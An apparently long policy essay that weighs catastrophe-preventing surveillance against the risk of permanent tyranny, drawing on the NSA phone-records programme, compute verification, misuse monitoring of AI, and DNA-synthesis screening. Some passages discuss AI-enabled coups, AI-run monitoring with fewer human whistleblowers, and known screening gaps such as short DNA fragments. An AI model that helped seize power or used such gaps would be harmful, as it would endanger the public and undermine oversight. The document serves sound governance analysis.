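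Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. Bostrom notes that total surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, since people with unpopular beliefs could no longer hide. For example, sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. If the police had caught every offender, many of the people whose lives eventually changed public opinion would have been in prison.

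His argument for surveillance requires only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, but nothing in the technology would restrict its use to those acts.

All of this is theory so far. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that to become permanent, a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours calls this "a tall order" that no past state came close to filling, though it sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make it achievable. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post that finds the threat of AI-enabled coups convincing, acknowledges that there is "little empirical work" on it.

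*AGI and Lock-In* also assumes that people can make AI systems reliably pursue assigned goals. If they can't, a regime that hands its police and army to AI may lose control of both. The regime would then not be permanent, though its subjects would be no better off.

### The phone-records programme

The United States has built at least one very large monitoring system and then shut it down. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk. It collected nearly all the records of certain phone companies, including those of purely domestic calls. Each record listed the phone numbers, date, time and length of a call, but not what anyone said.

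At first, the president authorised the programme and renewed it every 30 to 45 days. From May 2006, a secret court authorised it about every 90 days, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism. The analyst could then follow contacts three steps out from that number. If everyone had 100 contacts, with no overlap, three steps would lead from one suspect to a million people.

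Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the programme to the public in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) followed seven months later. The board is an independent agency within the executive branch, and its five members had access to classified files.

They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise, the records mostly gave investigators extra leads about people they already knew, largely duplicating the FBI's own work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection.

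The majority also concluded that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme, partly because records of the whole country's calls can't all be "relevant" to an investigation. Two members disagreed with that conclusion and with the recommendation to end the programme. The programme achieved very little, even though it worked as designed and the board found no sign that anyone had deliberately misused the records.

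Congress replaced the programme in June 2015, a month after a federal appeals court also found it unlawful. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of an approved target. According to the trade publication FCW, the NSA still obtained more than 434 million records in 2018 by targeting 11 people, although some were duplicates.

The new version did little better. In 2018 the NSA deleted everything it had collected this way, because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to hold, and it stopped using the system in early 2019. According to the board's second review, in February 2020, the programme had cost about $100 million since 2015. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) says that the NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports using the records, and only two gave the FBI information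 it didn't already have. The FBI looked into the person named in one of them and took no further action. The other led to the programme's only significant investigation.

The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the power permanent, while senior members of both parties wanted to end it. It expired on 15 March 2020, along with some less controversial powers, because the House and Senate never agreed on a renewal bill.

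### Would the same exits exist in an AI-run system?

Most of the formal checks on the phone programme were in place from 2006, but they were ineffective for the next seven years. The court kept renewing its orders, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was legal until after the leak. Congress extended the law twice without changing it. The oversight board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first newspaper story. The checks started to work only after one contractor chose to tell the public about the programme.

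An AI-run system might have far fewer people in a position to expose an illegal programme. Suppose each person who knows about the programme has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is about 63 per cent if 1,000 people know, but only 1 per cent if ten do.

On the other hand, AI systems could expose abuse more reliably than people if their developers trained them to refuse unlawful orders and report them, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. Auditors could also use AI to check every search instead of a sample. But these measures help only if someone independent can confirm how the systems were trained, and the people who would have to insist on that check are easy to remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without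 a quorum again.

The phone programme was also fairly easy to evaluate, because the board could review what each of its cases had contributed. Catastrophes are too rare for that kind of review. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent per century and monitoring lowers it to 4 per cent, the chance of going 20 years without one is 99.0 per cent without the system and 99.2 per cent with it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the system worked, yet its supporters could cite them as proof, and few politicians would want to be responsible for switching it off. Staged plots would be a better test, if the people running the system allowed them.

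Finally, nobody in Washington needed the phone records to stay in power. The NSA had grown tired of a system that produced legal trouble and few leads. A ruler who depended on a monitoring system to stay in power would have a strong reason to keep it, even if it caught few terrorists. The end of the phone programme shows that a democracy can close a useless system after a long delay. It is weak evidence that a democracy would close a useful one, and weaker still that a government would close one that helped keep it in power.

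### Weighing protection against permanence

The choice can be written as an inequality. Monitoring is worth having if

*p* × *r* > *q* × *v* + *c*

where

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the system,
- *r* is the share of that chance the system removes,
- *q* is the chance of permanent tyranny that the system adds,
- *v* is how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe, and
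- *c* is every other cost, including money, lost privacy and wrongful arrests, as a fraction of the catastrophe's harm.

Take *p* as 5 per cent and *r* as 20 per cent. The benefit is then 1 per cent of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, which is Bostrom's lower limit for devastation, that equals 12 million expected deaths and would justify a great deal of expense. But small values of *q* are enough to cancel it:

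| How bad tyranny is, relative to the catastrophe (*v*) | Highest acceptable *q*, no other costs | Highest acceptable *q* if *c* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 2% | 1.6% |
| Equally bad | 1% | 0.8% |
| Twice as bad | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.1% | 0.08% |

These numbers are illustrative and unmeasured, but they show that the decision could depend on a difference too small for any method of political forecasting to detect. If tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe and there are no other drawbacks, a system that adds 0.4 points to the risk of tyranny is worth building, but one that adds 0.6 is not.

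### How bad would a permanent tyranny be?

The answer depends mainly on which catastrophe the system is meant to prevent. Suppose a tyranny lasts for 1,000 years and makes every life 10 per cent less worth living. If 8 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years, about 100 billion people would live under it, and the loss would equal 10 billion whole lives. Against a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people and from which the world recovers, *v* is about 8. Against human extinction, *v* is about 0.1, if one counts the lives that extinction would prevent during those 1,000 years. *q* has to stay below about 0.12 per cent in the first case but could be as high as 10 per cent in the second.

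People who fear extinction have some reason to accept a risk of tyranny, because survivors might one day escape it. Caplan thinks this may be too optimistic and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. If most lives under such a regime were worse than not living at all, *v* would be above 1 in every case.

The two camps are closer on this point than they seem, and they disagree more about *q*. In the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, a defender replies that Bostrom would agree that totalitarianism carries astronomical risks.

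### How likely is it?

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He admits that the estimate involves guesswork. He would lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raise it to 25 per cent if that number falls to one. He warns that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could easily bring about something worse.

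On his figures, a monitoring system that required a single world government would raise the risk of tyranny from 5 to 25 per cent, so *q* would be 20 percentage points. Those figures cover a thousand years, so *p* must cover the same period. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 4 per cent per century lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand years from 40.1 to 33.5 per cent, which makes *p* 6.6 percentage points. The benefit would then outweigh the added risk of tyranny only if tyranny is less than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

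Most proposals for monitoring AI don't need a world government, and their supporters can reasonably say that Caplan's 25 per cent doesn't apply to these proposals. A chip registry doesn't reveal who opposes the president. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would each have a veto, so each would remain an outside competitor to the other. Inspecting data centres might make *q* negative, because it could expose a faction secretly training an AI system to seize power.

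The same treaty would gather the world's AI chips into a limited number of registered buildings. If AI systems do most of the work of governments and armies, whoever seizes those buildings would have a workforce nobody else could match. This resembles the third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Compute monitoring may therefore add some risk by concentrating power, though it adds little through surveillance.

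### A catastrophe could bring its own tyranny

Supporters of monitoring also argue that refusing it doesn't keep *q* at zero. Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The optimistic version of his story about easy nuclear weapons includes paid informers, frequent police raids on homes and execution on the spot. The phone-records programme began within weeks of an attack that killed about 3,000 people.

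Let *h* be the chance that a catastrophe leads to a permanent tyranny. Each catastrophe that monitoring prevents then also prevents some tyranny, and the inequality becomes

*p* × *r* × (1 + *h* × *v*) > *q* × *v* + *c*

If *h* is 30 per cent and tyranny is ten times as bad as the catastrophe, the highest acceptable *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, ignoring other drawbacks. The limit never falls below 0.3 per cent (*p* × *r* × *h*), however bad tyranny is, because at a *q* of 0.3 per cent the system prevents as much tyranny as it causes. So even someone who cares only about avoiding tyranny can't reject monitoring without estimating how often it would prevent a panic.

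But if monitoring removes 20 per cent of the risk and *p* is 5 per cent, a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe remains. After a catastrophe, a frightened government would have the cameras, records and staff ready for use. Suppose that raises the chance of a permanent tyranny afterwards from 30 to 50 per cent. It would add 0.8 percentage points to *q*, while preventing some catastrophes would reduce the risk of tyranny by only 0.3 points. If Ćirković is right that repression creates would-be destroyers, a harsh system would raise *p* as well.

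Building the system in calm times therefore lowers the risk of tyranny only if it prevents a large share of catastrophes or its designers can make it hard to expand in an emergency. If *h* were 30 per cent without the system and 50 per cent with it, *r* would have to exceed 40 per cent for the system to lower that risk.

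## Can monitoring be limited and still work?

Designers can make a monitoring system hard to expand by ensuring that it never collects what an abuser would want. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this aim **structured transparency**. The designers decide in advance who may learn what, when they may learn it, and how they may use it, then build the system so that nobody can learn more. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about its contents.

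A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but her driver's licence also shows her name and address. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Information is also easy to copy, so whoever receives it can pass it on. Appointing an overseer to prevent this adds one more person who sees all the information and could misuse it.

### A yes-or-no answer and nothing else

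Cryptography makes it possible to prove one fact while keeping the rest secret. Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 100 units of computation, and a company has used 30. The company wants to prove that it obeyed the limit without revealing the exact figure, which would help its competitors. The proof uses a hash function, which turns any number into another that looks random. Anyone can compute a number's hash, but in practice nobody can work out the number from its hash.

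1. A sealed meter on the company's chips counts the 30 units and subtracts them from an agreed maximum of 1,000, which leaves 970.
2. The meter picks a long random number and gives it to the company. It also hashes the number 970 times, feeding each result back in, and signs the final result.
3. The company hashes the random number 70 times. It gives the inspector the outcome, along with the meter's signed result.
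4. The inspector hashes the company's number another 900 times. Since 70 + 900 = 970, the outcome matches the signed result.

If the company had used 120 units, the meter would have hashed only 880 times. To produce a match after the inspector's 900 hashes, the company would have to run the hash backwards 20 times. A match therefore proves that the run used no more than 100 units. The inspector can't tell whether it used 100 or 30, because the company's number looks random either way.

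An inspector who could ask about other limits would learn more. Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one number among 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so somebody has to restrict which questions the inspector can ask.

The inspector also has to trust the meter, and no secure one exists yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but engineers designed the counters to help with debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

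Hardware could also keep a model secret while an inspector tests it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure areas on a chip that run only programs both sides have approved. Such a program could test the model for a dangerous ability and release only "pass" or "fail". But a pass would mean little if the test was poor, and the science of testing models is still young. Neither method can find undeclared chips.

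Trask and colleagues also warn that these tools are "morally agnostic". A government could use them to ask whether someone had given money to a protest, and learn nothing else about that person.

### Alarms that go to the customer

Software has to read a conversation to spot a plot in it, but a company can limit which people read it. Anthropic tries to do this with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it opened to eligible organisations as a public beta on 23 November 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

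Anthropic previously had agreements with some business customers not to store their conversations. Software checked each request separately, so it could miss an attack split across harmless-looking requests. Anthropic therefore began keeping conversations for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept.

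Under Anthropic's new system, the customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across a "rolling window" of traffic, whose length the announcement does not give. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case" that contains none of the conversation. The customer's security staff then read the flagged conversations and report to Anthropic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, writes that employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider can't review the conversations.

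This design works well when the customer is the victim. A bank, for example, wants to know if somebody has stolen its API key or if one of its AI agents has started breaking into other systems. It works much less well if the customer is the attacker, because a front company would receive the alarms about its own plot and could dismiss them. Anthropic would still control which organisations are eligible and what its models refuse to do, but it would give up the human review that exposed the platform behind the chikungunya requests.

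Even an honest customer has to find people to read the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The beta is too new to show how many customers read them promptly.

### Why scarce ingredients help

Authorities can leave most people unmonitored if an attack requires something that few people use. Nielsen recalls that the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor described a crude bomb made from plutonium, explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Governments guard the plutonium, so they don't need to monitor everyone who shops at hardware stores.

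Fewer users also means fewer false alarms, just as it would if AI companies offered advanced virology help only to vetted scientists.

| Ingredient | Who has an honest use for it | Where authorities can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | A small number of licensed sites | At those sites |
| Chips for training a frontier model | A few large companies | Chip factories and large data centres |
| Synthetic DNA | Thousands of laboratories | The companies that make it |
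| Chips for running a model | Almost any business | No single place |
| Glass, metal and batteries, as in Bostrom's imagined bomb | Everyone | No single place |

A useful control point needs an ingredient that attackers can't replace and few enough suppliers that someone can check them all. Synthetic DNA meets these conditions fairly well for now.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA online from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders verifies the customer's identity and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist examines the order and may ask the customer to explain it before the company decides whether to ship it.

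The company learns what the customer is making, but the government finds out only if the company reports it. Some systems hide even more, such as SecureDNA, a free screening service that encrypts each sequence so it can check for a match without learning what the customer ordered.

AI poses a problem for DNA screening because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles the original. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs on fragments of such redesigned sequences, after developers had patched the programs to catch them. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), and the other two improved after an upgrade.

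Good software doesn't help if suppliers don't use it well. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. This result is much more worrying than that of the software test, because it shows what an attacker could have obtained.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent refers to suppliers that screen, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order about 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). But a plotter who tries five suppliers would have about an 81 per cent chance of finding one that ships (1 − 0.72⁵). Suppliers would therefore have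 to report refused orders, so that the first refusal starts an investigation. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep plotters from learning which suppliers are lax.

The United States has been slow to adopt rules for nucleic acid screening. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

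The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report on it in *Science*. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, ending around October 2027.

The experts quoted in the report welcome the policy but identify several gaps:

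- It doesn't cover researchers without federal funding, or people outside the United States.
- Suppliers need not screen sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, and Esvelt warns that someone could join up many short pieces from different suppliers.
- It applies only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may buy back older ones but don't have to.
- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can also alter existing DNA without synthesising it from scratch.
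- The standards institute NIST has to do much of the work quickly and may not get enough money for it.

Congress could close the first gap, at least within the United States. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the legislative text already exists. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), a Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write the screening rules. According to American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and include audits and adversarial tests. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might then screen orders everywhere to keep access to the American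 market.

Universal screening appears cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. Screening also affects far fewer people than monitoring everyone's conversations or purchases.

### Duties on a few developers

States have taken a similar approach to AI by regulating the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting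 deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

None of these laws requires a company to tell the state who its users are or what they ask. Officials learn how the company manages risk, but mostly have to rely on the company's own account until the audits begin. TD Bank's monitoring programme looked adequate on paper, so auditors would need to test safeguards with staged plots as well as read documents. An auditor the company chooses and pays would have some reason to be lenient.

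The laws also miss small developers. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model a year later with 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. Incident reports may also arrive only after the harm, so the laws prevent attacks mainly by making companies more careful.

### Warrants, keys and expiry dates

Narrow controls can also limit when investigators can use broader records. If a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order, investigators could use the report to get a warrant from a judge for that customer's payments and AI conversations, which the bank and the AI company have kept but the government has never seen. This would meet much of the need for old records that the National Academies committee identified, without giving officials a database of everyone's activity. It fails if nothing raises the first suspicion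 or if the records no longer exist, and records kept for only 30 days would be of little use against a plot that takes a year.

Warrants are a real but imperfect check. From 1979 to 2012, the secret court that approves national security surveillance in the United States rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. The court is less passive than this suggests. Over three months in 2013, it required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. But the judges normally hear only the government's side. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general checked the supporting files for 25 FBI applications and found apparent errors in all of them, although the department later judged nearly all the errors immaterial.

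Keeping the records away from investigators works only if the record holder is willing to refuse requests for them. Bank of America, for example, voluntarily handed over its list of card users. Dividing control of the records is a stronger safeguard, and Trask and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for doing so. For example, five independent bodies could each hold part of a key, with any three able to unlock a record together. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an improper request, the request would succeed about 0.9 per cent of the time. A genuine emergency request would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time if each had a 95 per cent chance of approving it.

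One programmer could not remove such a lock the way the consultant in Mali removed the warrant check. But the calculation assumes that the five decide independently, and they would not if one president could dismiss them all.

Expiry dates have a poor record of ending surveillance powers. In 2001 Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two, including the one used for the phone-records programme, lasted until March 2020. Even when Section 702 expired in June 2026, existing court orders let collection under it continue for another nine months.

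An expiry date can still be useful as a threat. The need to renew Section 702 gave the FBI a strong reason to reduce its improper searches. The threat works only while legislators are willing to let the power lapse, and they are least likely to be willing just after an attack.

Nielsen is more hopeful about new designs. He observes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so designers have hardly tried some obvious improvements. This is a good reason to experiment, but it isn't evidence that the improvements would survive a hostile government.

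### Defence that needs no suspects

Some protections don't require monitoring individuals. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's ability to expand such solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threats it creates.

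Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. Masks, better ventilation and other measures that block 70 per cent of transmission would reduce that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink even if nobody knew who released the virus. Such defences also make imperfect monitoring more useful. If monitoring stops half of all attacks and defences prevent 80 per cent of the deaths from the rest, 10 per cent of the expected deaths remain.

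Governments have been reluctant to pay for this. In 2021 an independent panel set up by the G20 called for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. Financial compliance in the United States alone costs an estimated $59 billion a year, almost four times as much. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety because many of the people who benefit don't pay for it, so the money would have to come largely from governments, or perhaps from a tax on dangerous technologies.

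Defence has gaps too. It takes years to build, and it works best against threats that somebody has foreseen.

### If dangerous abilities become cheap and common

Bostrom's supporters can reply that narrow monitoring works only while the scarce ingredient stays scarce. Nielsen calculates that if someone could efficiently turn electricity into nuclear explosive energy, a kilotonne of it would cost about $50,000. Energy is therefore not the obstacle to making nuclear weapons, and a discovery that removed the need for plutonium or enriched uranium would make today's controls almost useless. He calls cheap, simple and immensely destructive methods "recipes for ruin", and nobody can rule out that such methods exist.

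This reply is already fairly strong for cyberattacks. These attacks need few physical ingredients, and access to the best models may stay scarce for only a year or so before open-weight models catch up. Narrow monitoring can delay such attacks while people fix their software, but it can't prevent them indefinitely.

The case for comprehensive monitoring is weaker for biological attacks. AI can spread the knowledge needed, but an attacker still has to obtain the organism or its DNA and do the laboratory work, and a control on any necessary step can stop the attack. Those steps would become harder to control if benchtop DNA synthesizers spread widely and robots or AI instructions made the laboratory work easy.

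Broad surveillance would also work less well in that world. Someone who needs only common ingredients and ordinary equipment looks much like everyone else who uses them. Cameras would record the plotter, but the software would have to recognise a rare plot among billions of similar but innocent activities.
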